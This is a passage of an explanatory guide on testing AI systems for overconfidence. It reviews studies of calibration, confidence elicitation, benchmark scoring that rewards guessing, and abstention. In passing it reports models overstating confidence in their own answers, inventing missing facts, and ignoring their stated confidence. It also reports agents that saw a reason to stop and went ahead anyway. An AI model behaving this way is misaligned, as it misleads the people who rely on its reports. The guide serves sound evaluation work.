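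This comparison shows that post-training harms calibration, but it does not isolate the effect of human preferences, because post-training also includes training on example answers. Leng and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, provide more specific evidence. They studied reward models, programs that score a language model's responses during training in place of human judges. These programs often gave higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they were correct. Training a language model to earn high scores would therefore teach it to express more confidence.

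Post-training makes the problem worse but cannot be the only cause, because base models also state percentages that don't match their accuracy. In a further test, the researchers showed each model all four answer options in turn and asked for the probability that each was right. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 39 points for the base models and 61 points for the post-trained models in the chat format. These gaps are larger than in an ordinary test because three of every four options were wrong.

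### Higher confidence in a model's own answers

The chat format may matter because it marks which answers are the model's own. To test this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same question and answer, with the answer presented either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They then asked the models how likely the answer was to be right.

The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 18 points when they stated a percentage, 27 points when they chose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high", and 16 points when the researchers measured confidence by the token probability the model gave to "true". GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, showed differences of 11, 22 and 8 points on the same three measures. The effect also appeared on maths problems and on questions without answer options.

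Flattery of the user can't explain this result, because flattery would have raised the model's confidence in the user's answers. The researchers think a model treats having produced an answer as evidence that the answer is right. However, the experiment also included options the model would not have chosen, so it shows the effect of labelling an answer as the model's own, not the effect of having worked it out.

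This effect explains only part of the overconfidence, because the models were also too confident in the users' answers. Only one of the four options could be right, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%. The totals ranged from 135% to 243%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence, even when the options appeared as the user's answers. They ranged from 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers.

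The evidence is mixed on whether agents are more confident about their own work. Kaddour and colleagues asked models to judge code written by their own model and by others. GPT-5.2-Codex gave forecasts 23 points higher for its own code, but Gemini 3 Pro gave forecasts 19 points higher for GPT's code than for its own. Forecasts were too high for every combination of judging model and coding model.

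*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence with all three methods it tested for asking agents about their confidence. It suggests that an agent that has committed to an action has a reason to defend it. This may be true of agents that rate their own work, but the reviewers in Kaddour's study were also overconfident, and they had not done the work they were judging.

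### Components inside the model that raise stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of overconfidence inside two small models with 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They collected wrong answers that a model had given with high confidence, replaced each with the right answer, and asked for the model's confidence again. In some cases confidence fell sharply, even though the answer was now right. The researchers used these cases to trace which internal components had kept confidence in the wrong answer high.

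A small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the effect. Each model has more than 500,000 connections of the kind the researchers studied. Removing the 3,000 most important ones eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's internal preference for high confidence figures over low ones. Altering the ten most influential components also reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a set of trivia questions, from 49 to 11 points in one model and from 57 to 2 in the other.

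These interventions are good evidence that the components help cause overconfidence in these models. However, lowering confidence on every answer can also close the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the results do not show that the models became better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. A check on a 7-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but commercial models are probably much larger and may work differently.

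*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that a model can contain better information about its accuracy than it reports. The paper studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of them, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80. The internal pattern that tracked stated confidence was almost unrelated to the one that tracked accuracy, so the information about likely errors had little influence on the percentage the model stated.

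The two patterns were weakly aligned when the model only rated its chance of answering correctly, but pointed in opposite directions when it had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same response. This seems to conflict with LifeEval, where reasoning models were well calibrated when they gave their working and confidence together. The models in the two studies differed in size and training, so a tester would have to try both ways of asking on the system they are evaluating.

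Both studies explain how a model produces an inflated figure. They do not explain why training created these internal patterns in the first place.

### Scoring that gives no credit for declining

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the tests developers use to compare models encourage overconfident guesses. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. As a result, a model that always guesses will score at least as well as an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know.

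The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still rank below an answer with invented facts. Such scoring can mislead a buyer. On SimpleQA, according to the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined often and made far fewer errors.

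Kalai and colleagues propose a different rule, which the test instructions should state openly. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the model's chance of being right, is above the threshold t, so the model should answer only then. A wrong answer loses 1 point when t = 0.5, 3 points when t = 0.75, and 9 points when t = 0.9. Setting t to 0 removes the penalty and brings back ordinary accuracy scoring.

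In the high-confidence band of the running example, the system gave 400 answers with a mean confidence of 98% and got 352 right. Under the rule, with the office's threshold of 95% (t = 0.95), each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 0.95/0.05 = 19 points. At its stated confidence, the system should earn an average of (0.98 − 0.95)/0.05 = +0.60 points per answer. Its accuracy, the only figure ordinary scoring would report, was 88%, so it earned an average of (0.88 − 0.95)/0.05 = −1.40. Its total was 352 − 48 × 19 = −560 points, whereas declining all 400 cases would have scored 0.

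Each point is worth 5 to the office, because a right answer saves a check that costs 5. The system's confidence implies a total of +240 points, which matches the 1,200 that the office expected to save by skipping the checks. The actual total was −560 points, which matches its loss of 2,800.

A model can also decline to answer too often. Kate Soule of IBM warned, according to IBM Think, that a model that always outputs "I don't know" would not be very useful. The proposed rule accounts for this by giving a model that declines every question a score of 0, so it scores higher if it answers only when its chance of being correct is above the threshold.

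The argument about incentives is convincing, but the evidence that scoring has made models overconfident is indirect. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. With ordinary instructions, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the instructions stated the scoring, the same approach improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining. The experiment shows that scoring can change which method a developer prefers, but not how much of the overconfidence in existing models came from such choices.

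Scoring is also a better explanation for wrong answers than for inflated confidence percentages. Accuracy tests reward a model for guessing instead of declining to answer, but not for attaching 98% to the guess. A model could guess and state 20% confidence without losing a point.

### Where a tester should look

Overconfidence is most likely in difficult cases that the system still answers with high confidence. A test of mostly easy cases could miss it completely, since most of the models that were overconfident on logic puzzles were underconfident on reading comprehension.

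A tester should also include questions that the system cannot answer from the information it has, such as one about a date that is not in the supplied documents. The system should decline to answer these, and a test with only answerable questions will not show whether it ever declines.

A test should use the same model version, message format and way of reporting confidence as the system in daily use. In GPT-5.2, moving an answer from the assistant's message to the user's message changed the model's confidence by 8 to 22 points, so a result from one setup may not hold for another.

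To test an agent, the tester needs to know whether each complete task succeeded. Another model's opinion is a poor substitute, even when several models agree. Before work began on the programming tasks, the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study predicted whether it would succeed. They agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

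## Getting a confidence figure from the system under test

Testers should record the same confidence figure that people or software will receive when the system is in use. This could be a percentage that a nurse sees beside each suggestion, or a score that payment software reads and no person sees.

A language model can produce several confidence figures for the same answer, and they often disagree. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong et al., 2025) found that the percentages GPT-4.1 stated differed from its accuracy by an average of 17.6 points, while its token probabilities differed by only 7.4. If users read the stated percentages but a tester measured token probabilities, the test would understate the error users see by more than half.

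Other signals are still useful for diagnosis. If the stated percentages are poor but the token probabilities are good, the developer could display the token probabilities instead, though that would be a different system and would need its own test.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier score | The program's output | None |
| Token probabilities | An interface that returns them | Little or none |
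| Stated percentage | Any text interface | A few more tokens |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Any text interface, with randomness switched on | One full answer per sample |
| Wording rated as a probability | The text of the answer | A call to a second model, or a person's time |
| Plain answer counted as certain | The text of the answer | None |

### Classifier scores

The tester should record the score that the live software uses, after any rescaling or rounding, along with the chosen category and the model version. A score from an earlier stage may differ from the one that triggers a payment or an alert.

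Scores that add up to 1 can mislead when an input belongs to none of the categories. A program that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" has to divide its scores between those two even if someone uploads an X-ray of a wrist, and it may give one of them 0.97.

The tester also needs to know what the score measures. The 93 in the Dillon case was a similarity score, not an estimate of the chance that the match was correct, so a gap between it and the system's accuracy would not show that the system was overconfident. The comparison would still be worthwhile if officers read such scores as probabilities, because it would show how far that reading misleads them.

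### Token probabilities

Token probabilities are easiest to use when the answer is one of a few options. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) gives each option a single-token label, such as A, B, C or D, and ends the prompt with a fixed phrase such as "Final answer:". The tester then reads the probability that each label is the next token. Some of the probability goes to other tokens, so the tester divides each label's probability by the total for all the labels. If A has 0.60, B 0.12, C 0.03 and D 0.01, the total is 0.76 and the confidence in A is 0.60/0.76, or about 79%.

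Getting these figures may require changes to the system. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) obtained them from Gemini 2.0 Flash, through an interface that returned the 20 most likely tokens. To do so, the researchers replaced their usual structured response with a single letter, and they warn against comparing accuracy between the two versions. Some suppliers don't provide token probabilities. Tao and colleagues have no token-probability results for Claude models or OpenAI's reasoning models.

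A longer answer has a probability for every token, and the tester has to combine them into one figure. Suppose a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Multiplying them gives 36%, taking the cube root of the product to adjust for length gives 71%, and using the lowest of the three gives 50%. The same answer could look doubtful or fairly safe depending on the formula, so the tester should use the live system's formula or, for diagnosis, choose one before seeing the results.

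Answer probabilities can also mislead when the system is a reasoning model. If the model's reasoning already contains "so the answer is C", the probability of "C" in the final answer mostly measures whether the model will repeat that conclusion, so it will be close to 100% even when C is wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that these probabilities can be "heavily saturated" after long reasoning. For some tests, the researchers therefore cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asked for a one-token answer.

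Even reading token probabilities at the 95% point may be too late. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five models generated 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. If the probabilities are read much earlier, though, the model may not have finished solving the problem. A tester who uses token probabilities from a reasoning model should report where in the response they came from.

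### A stated percentage

To get a stated percentage, the tester asks the model to answer and then to give the probability, from 0 to 100, that its answer is right. A fixed format, such as a last line beginning "Confidence:", lets a program extract the number. If the live system already asks for a confidence figure, the test should use that system's exact prompt.

If the tester has to add a request for a confidence figure, they should check that the answers stay as accurate as before, which they usually do. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared prompts with and without the request on eight tasks and found no change in accuracy. But a badly chosen request can sharply reduce accuracy. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked small models to choose from ten phrases ranging from "No chance"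 to "Almost certain". Most of the models that had answered 59% to 76% of trivia questions correctly when asked for a percentage got fewer than 5% right when asked to choose a phrase.

#### Small models that are almost always certain

Cacioli's main finding was that the models' stated confidence percentages were nearly useless. He gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more on 91.7% of the answers that his program could read. The lowest rate was 72.4%, and two models never stated a confidence below 50% across more than 500 questions.

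Rescaling a signal like this can't show which answers deserve less confidence. Cacioli therefore recommends checking the spread of the figures before measuring calibration. A signal fails his check if it has fewer than three distinct values or puts more than 95% of answers on the same side of 50%.

He used one short prompt and switched randomness off, so a different prompt might produce more varied figures from the same models. However, Wang, Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in three small reasoning models on maths problems (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). Fewer than 5% of the models' responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and the figures were mostly high for wrong answers as well as right ones.

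#### Rounding

Larger models use more of the scale, but they still mostly give a few round numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, maths and common misconceptions. Between 89% and 97% of the confidence percentages were multiples of 5, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave exactly 95 on 42.1% of questions and was right on 85% of those.

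This makes the exact cut-off very important. If the office in the running example used a model that reported confidence the way GPT-5.2 does, about 421 of its 1,000 cases would have a confidence of exactly 95%. The office would act on all of them unchecked if its rule were "95% or more", but would check them all if the rule were "more than 95%". The tester therefore has to copy the live rule exactly, including how the software treats a confidence equal to the cut-off.

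Changing the confidence scale can help a little. All the models separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. But when Dai and Wang offered a scale from 60 to 100, the ratings crowded near the top and the separation got worse. A developer might adopt the 0–20 scale, but a tester shouldn't use it to assess a product that displays percentages from 0 to 100.

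#### Prompt wording

The tone of a prompt can also change the percentage. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* added short approving, critical or irrelevant remarks before the question. These remarks consistently raised stated confidence and weakened its relationship with the models' token probabilities. Telling the models to match their stated confidence to those probabilities had no significant effect.

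Other studies suggest that stated confidence is fairly stable. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet answered 100 questions with two versions of the confidence request, and the two sets of figures correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found high stability across rewordings, though less in models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

Confidence figures from two wordings can correlate highly and still differ in how overconfident they are. If a new wording raised every figure by 10 points, the correlation would be perfect, but overconfidence would rise by 10 points too. A tester who wants to know how much the wording matters should check the correlation and also compare average confidence under each wording.

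Confidence figures can also change between runs when the prompt stays the same. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the percentages for the same questions and answers had a correlation of only 0.63 between two runs. Repeating part of the test will show how much a case's confidence figure varies by chance.

### Agreement among repeated samples

A tester can also ask the same question several more times and use the share of new answers that match the original as the confidence figure. Suppose a system reads the total on an invoice as $4,180. If the tester submits the invoice ten more times and gets $4,180 eight times and $4,810 twice, the confidence is 80%.

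The samples need some randomness, because without it the model would normally give the same answer every time. Answers that mean the same thing, such as "$4,180" and "4180 dollars", should count as agreeing. The tester should compare the samples with the answer the system actually gave. Replacing that answer with the most common sample would test a different, often more accurate system. Tao and colleagues found that taking the most common of ten answers raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model, from 69.7% to 72.3%.

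Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If a model would repeat an answer 80% of the time in the long run, all ten samples would still agree about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The answer would then get a confidence of 100% and enter the office's high-confidence band.

More samples would reduce this error, but they can't expose a consistent mistake. Suppose another invoice prints the total before tax in bold and the amount due in small type below it. If the model picks the bold figure every time, the confidence will be 100% whether we take ten samples or a hundred, although the answer is wrong. Agreement measures how likely the model is to repeat an answer, which is a good guide to accuracy only if its wrong answers vary.

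*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors and describes a way to find them. For every wrong answer in a test, the researchers generated 15 more samples and checked whether they all meant the same as the original. This method requires reference answers, which a tester has but a daily user does not, so in daily use a self-consistent error looks just like a reliable answer.

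Some published results make agreement look like a better measure of confidence than it is. Cacioli (2026) reports in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* that ten samples from Gemma 3 4B separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. But the study's measure counted how many samples were right, not how many agreed, so calculating it requires the reference answers. On 729 of another 2,000 questions in the study, all ten samples were wrong. If the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times on some of those questions, an agreement score would have rated those answers as certain.

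### Confidence expressed in words

When a system expresses doubt only in its wording, the tester has to convert that wording into a probability. The tester first removes any stated percentage so it can't influence the rating. A person or a second language model then reads the question and answer and estimates how sure the answer sounds. Tao and colleagues used Llama 4 Maverick for this and gave it examples. An answer beginning "I think" scored 0.8, and one that said it didn't know scored 0.

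The researchers checked that this model ranked phrases sensibly, from "almost certain" down to "highly unlikely". A correct ranking is enough to measure discrimination, but measuring overconfidence also requires accurate numbers. If the rater treats "probably" as 85% and users treat it as 70%, the test will overstate the confidence of those answers by 15 percentage points. Ratings from a small group of intended users would show whether the model's numbers match theirs.

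Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models choose from a fixed list of confidence phrases and converted the phrases to equally spaced numbers, so they didn't need a rater. This method is cheap and repeatable, but the researchers chose the spacing themselves, so it isn't evidence of what the phrases mean to readers.

Counting a plain answer as 100% confident, as described earlier, requires only the answer itself. But every plain answer then gets the same figure, so the tester would need another signal to decide which ones to check.

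### How the methods compare

Tao and colleagues compared stated percentages, token probabilities and rated wording in 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 hard multiple-choice questions. The table shows six of the models, all since superseded. The gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

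| Model | Gap: percentage | Gap: tokens | Gap: wording | Discrimination: percentage | Discrimination: tokens | Discrimination: wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 16.6 | 75% | 68% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.7 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 72% | 71% | 74% |
| Grok 3 | 8.1 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 79% | 70% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.5 | – | 9.4 | 78% | – | 74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9 | – | 11.8 | 76% | – | 75% |
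| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.1 | 36.6 | 33.4 | 60% | 54% | 76% |

Averaged over all 80 models, wording performed best, beating the next-best method by roughly 10% on both measures. But token probabilities had the smallest gap for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, and stated percentages were best for Grok and DeepSeek.

Several features of the study favoured the wording method over the token method. The prompt told the models to hedge when they were unsure, which a live system's prompt may not do. The smallest models often failed to follow the instructions, and the rater tended to give those responses low confidence. Many of those responses were wrong, so the rater did well partly by detecting badly formed responses rather than doubt. The token method also averaged over the whole response, including the explanation, so it partly measured how predictable the explanation was.

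The researchers tested agreement among ten samples on only one family of models, Qwen3, where it had the smallest gap at every size. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the gap was 8.2 points, compared with 14.9 for token probabilities, 21.8 for wording and 22.8 for stated percentages. For the 8-billion-parameter version, agreement's gap was still 22.6 points. Agreement may be worth the extra sampling as a diagnostic signal, but the best method for one model may be a poor choice for another.

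### Replies that the program cannot read

Some replies will not contain a confidence figure that a program can extract. The model may reach its length limit before it finishes, fail to follow the format or write "maybe 60 or 70". Researchers often drop these replies. Tao and colleagues dropped 17% of replies on average.

Leaving out replies that a program can't read can change the measured accuracy substantially. Suppose the program can read 830 of 1,000 replies, and 664 of those 830 (80%) are right. Accuracy on the full set is 66.4% if the other 170 are all wrong and 83.4% if they are all right.

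It is hard to predict which way dropping replies will skew the results. Dropping hedged replies raises average confidence because it removes low-confidence answers. In Cacioli's study of seven models, the program failed to read 18.8% of right answers but only 10.1% of wrong ones, so dropping the unread answers made the models look less accurate and therefore more overconfident. In the smallest models that Tao and colleagues tested, badly formed responses were often wrong, so dropping them would make the models look more accurate.

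A tester should treat each unreadable reply as the live system would. If the software would send the reply to a person, the tester should count it as declined. If a user would read the text directly, someone should rate its wording by hand. The test report should give the number of unreadable replies, separately for right and wrong answers where possible.

### Whether models act on the confidence they state

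A model that states 60% confidence may still answer when a mistake would be heavily penalized. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a scoring rule equivalent to that of Kalai and colleagues, using penalties of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of λ, a model should answer only if its probability of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is about 91% for a penalty of 10.

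The models almost never declined to answer, however large the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty grew. On a set of very difficult academic questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%. It would have declined most questions if it had followed its own confidence figures, but its decisions matched them only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference for any of them.

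The researchers then applied the threshold outside the model, discarding any answer whose stated confidence fell below it. This raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved but still scored below 0, the score for declining every question. Software can enforce a threshold that the model doesn't apply, but it can't correct for stated confidence that is too high.

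Most of the models were small or fast versions. In the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues, four larger models did decline more often when the threshold rose, though not often enough. A tester should therefore record the percentage the system states and whether it answers or declines as separate results, and should not use one to predict the other. If the live software applies its own threshold, the test should include it.

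### When to ask an agent

An agent's confidence can change during a task, so the tester should ask for it at the point where someone would use it to make a decision. A figure given before the work helps a user decide whether to delegate the task, one given during the work can prompt a person to step in, and one given afterwards helps a user decide whether the result needs review. A good test result at one point does not show that the figures are reliable at the others.

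Kaddour and colleagues asked for a confidence figure at all three points. Before the work began, the forecasting agent could read the task and the existing code but could not run or change anything, so it could not base its forecast on an attempt at the solution. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts at this stage averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

The researchers asked for forecasts after 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps. A live system can't use this schedule, because nobody knows how many steps a task will take until it ends. It could instead request a forecast after every 20 steps, or before any action that is hard to undo, and the test should use the same trigger. Asking the working agent for a forecast may change what it does next. Giving a copy of the record to a separate agent and asking that agent instead avoids this, but the test is fair only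 if the live system does the same.

When a forecast is requested after the work is done, the wording of the request affects both the forecast and the cost. An ordinary review took an average of 12.7 steps and cost $0.23 per task, while asking the reviewer to search for bugs first took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52. The search reduced the share of failed tasks given at least a 70% chance of success from 72% to 45%.

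None of the three points was clearly the best for separating successes from failures, so a tester can ask for a forecast at more than one if the budget allows. Using the lower of the forecasts made before and after the work reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's average gap from 42 to 32 points. Combining forecasts this way is useful for diagnosis, but it belongs in the main test only if the live system does the same.

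## Choosing the test cases

A tester needs to know how overconfident the system is in everyday work and how it behaves on the cases most likely to mislead it. One collection of cases can't show both, so testers usually draw a random sample of real work, then add separate sets of hard, unfamiliar and unanswerable cases.

### Drawing a representative sample

The tester starts by describing the intended use in enough detail to decide which cases fall within it. The description includes who will use the system, at which sites, on what inputs and at what stage of the work. For example, an insurer's fraud model may receive only the claims that pass an earlier filter, so a sample of all claims would include cases the model will never process.

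The next step is to list every case from a recent period and choose from the list at random. The period should be long enough to cover regular changes, such as winter illnesses or end-of-year invoices. If one customer sends hundreds of invoices in the same odd format, the tester should limit how many enter the sample, because one repeated mistake would otherwise look like many separate ones. The number of cases to draw depends on the acceptance criteria.

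Convenient records often leave out the cases that matter most. The office in the running example has no checked answers from its high-confidence band, so the tester would have to sample some of those cases and find the right answers. Lenders have a similar gap, because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

Blurred scans and half-finished forms belong in the sample if the system receives them in daily use. Removing them makes the test easier than the work the system does in practice.

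### Why added cases need separate results

A random sample contains few rare cases. If 1% of patients have an implant that shows up on scans, a sample of 1,000 will include only about ten of them. Adding more of these patients shows how the system handles them, but it also changes the mix of cases and so the average.

In the running example, average confidence is 84.5% and accuracy is 76.5%, so the system is overconfident by 8 points. Suppose the tester adds 250 hard cases, on which average confidence is 80% but accuracy is only 50%. Overconfidence across all 1,250 cases is then 12.4 points. If the tester added 500 hard cases instead, it would be 15.3 points. The system hasn't changed, and the combined figure mostly reflects how many hard cases the tester chose to add.

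The test report should therefore list overconfidence as 8 points for everyday use and 30 points for the hard set. The 30-point figure shows how overconfident the system can be on hard cases, but not how often those cases occur.

The tester can combine the results if the added cases are a random sample of a group whose share of real cases is known. Suppose 2% of real cases involve a rare condition, and the system is overconfident by 30 points on a random sample of 200 of them and by 7.5 points on all other cases. Its overconfidence in daily use is then 0.98 × 7.5 + 0.02 × 30, or about 8 points. This doesn't work for questions the tester invented, because nobody knows how often users will ask similar ones.

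### The sets to add

*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) points out that most tests of uncertainty use a fixed range of inputs, well-formed questions and a list of options that always includes the right one. Clinical practice often breaks all three assumptions. The test sets below cover these gaps and a few others.

| Added set | How to make it | What a sound system does |
|---|---|---|
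| Hard cases | Choose cases on which experts disagreed or wanted a second opinion | Answers with lower confidence, or declines |
| Missing information | Delete one fact that the answer depends on | Names the missing fact, asks for it or declines |
| False premise | Build a wrong assumption into the question | Points out the assumption |
| No correct option | Replace the right option with a wrong one | Rejects all the options |
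| New site or period | Sample from a hospital, branch or month that the developer did not use | Lowers its confidence by as much as its accuracy falls |
| Rare subgroup | Sample extra cases of an uncommon type | Lowers its confidence by as much as its accuracy falls |
| Misleading context | Add a wrong diagnosis, an irrelevant document or a confident remark | Keeps the right answer, or becomes less sure |

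The tester should choose the hard cases without looking at the system's answers. A set of cases that an earlier version got wrong would probably exaggerate the new version's overconfidence, because the two versions are likely to share many mistakes.

Every answer to an unanswerable question is wrong, so a system's overconfidence on these questions equals the average confidence of the answers it gives. The unanswerable sets also need answerable questions of the same kind, as controls, because otherwise a system that declined every question would get a perfect score.

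### Missing information and false premises

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public collection of such questions, with more than 35,000 prompts from 20 datasets. Some of the questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training or depend on personal opinion. Others come with context that is missing a detail, or leave the user's intention unclear. Inspect Evals has a ready-made version that testers can run.

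A single missing fact can make a question unanswerable. In one of the researchers' examples, a dog's owner says that the vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. For maths and science, the researchers copied answerable problems and deleted everything before the final question. A tester can imitate real work more closely by deleting one deciding fact and asking an expert to confirm that the remaining information isn't enough to answer the question.

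Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2025 or earlier. The models declined to answer nearly all of one set of questions with no known answers, but they tried to answer almost all the unanswerable questions in a medical set. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining.

#### Reasoning models

Training models to reason seemed to make them worse at declining to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found an average drop of 24% in how often the reasoning models declined appropriately. The drop also appeared in maths and science, where such training usually raises accuracy. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite final answer, sometimes after inventing a missing fact.

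Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule, and the researchers got mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1. But a later study, *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), found a similar pattern in newer models. When given 6,069 pairs of images and robot instructions, models in the GPT 5.4 family declined less often at higher reasoning levels, so a tester should not assume that more reasoning is safer. Changes in training may help, as *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports.

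Some recent models appear to handle missing information much better. According to second-hand figures in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing content in 93.8% of prompts with a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder. It scored 80.0% on false premises, only 4 points above Claude Opus 4.6.

#### Why ordinary confidence can miss a false premise

A model's confidence may show whether it is likely to know an answer but not whether the question makes sense. Wagner's *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested this in five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. A score based on token probabilities favoured a right answer over a wrong one 64% to 84% of the time, but favoured an answerable question over an unanswerable one only 54% to 67% of the time.

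The results were worse on real questions from Reddit, where the same kind of score separated sound premises from false ones only 50% to 58% of the time, little better than guessing. Telling a model to check the premise did not solve this, because it then challenged sound premises too. Larger commercial models may do better, but a good result on ordinary questions doesn't show that a confidence threshold will catch false premises.

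#### Agents that should stop

An agent declines by not acting. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes tasks in which the reason to stop appears only after the agent has started work. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped correctly in 79.4% of these runs and GPT-5.5 in 67.7%. In another 28.1% of its runs, GPT-5.5 saw the relevant information but went ahead anyway. A test that records only whether the agent looked for problems would miss these failures.

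### A clinical test with 500 exam questions

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested both misleading context and missing options. They gave five models 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams, and asked for an answer and a confidence figure.

One experiment added notes of increasing strength, from a warning that some clinical details might be incomplete to a warning that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. The other experiment replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

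The table counts a wrong answer as a confident error if the model's confidence was above 80%. The rates are shares of all questions.

| Model | Right | Mean confidence | Confident errors | Confident errors with strongest note | Declined after removal | Confident errors after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% | 13.0% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
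| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% | 16.2% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 22.2% | 21.2% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% | 49.2% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

On the ordinary questions, GPT-5 was only 4.4 points more accurate than GPT-4o, but it made less than a fifth as many confident errors. Almost every wrong answer from Mistral was a confident error.

These rates are not the error rates within the high-confidence band. In the running example, 48 confident errors are 4.8% of all 1,000 cases but 12% of the 400 cases that the office doesn't check. The study's 80% cut-off is also lower than the office's 95%.

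#### What the warning notes tested

Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models failed to respond to uncertainty, because the strongest note lowered average confidence by only about 1 to 4 points. But the notes removed no information, and accuracy changed by less than 3 points, so a well-calibrated model's confidence should also have changed little. The experiment shows how a warning affects the models' confidence, but not whether their confidence falls when facts are missing.

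The notes also reduced confident errors, from 18.0% to 13.0% for GPT-4o and from 24.8% to 16.2% for GPT-4o-mini. To test whether a model detects missing information, a tester would have to delete a real finding from the case, such as a blood test result.

#### What happened without the correct option

When the correct option was removed, no model declined as many as 40% of the questions. GPT-5 declined about half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many confident errors, because it gave most of its wrong answers with confidence of 80% or less. An office that checked every answer with confidence of 80% or less would therefore be safer with GPT-5.

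The published figures for LLaMA-3 are inconsistent. The study reports wrong answers on 79.8% of questions but confident errors on 82.8%, although confident errors are a subset of wrong answers.

The wording of the new option may also have discouraged models from choosing it. The patient's details were still complete, so a model that could work out the answer had reason to reject "insufficient information". "None of these options is correct" would have been more accurate. The ordinary questions had no option to decline, so the study can't show whether a model declined because the answer was missing or because it often declines.

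### Controls for questions with no correct option

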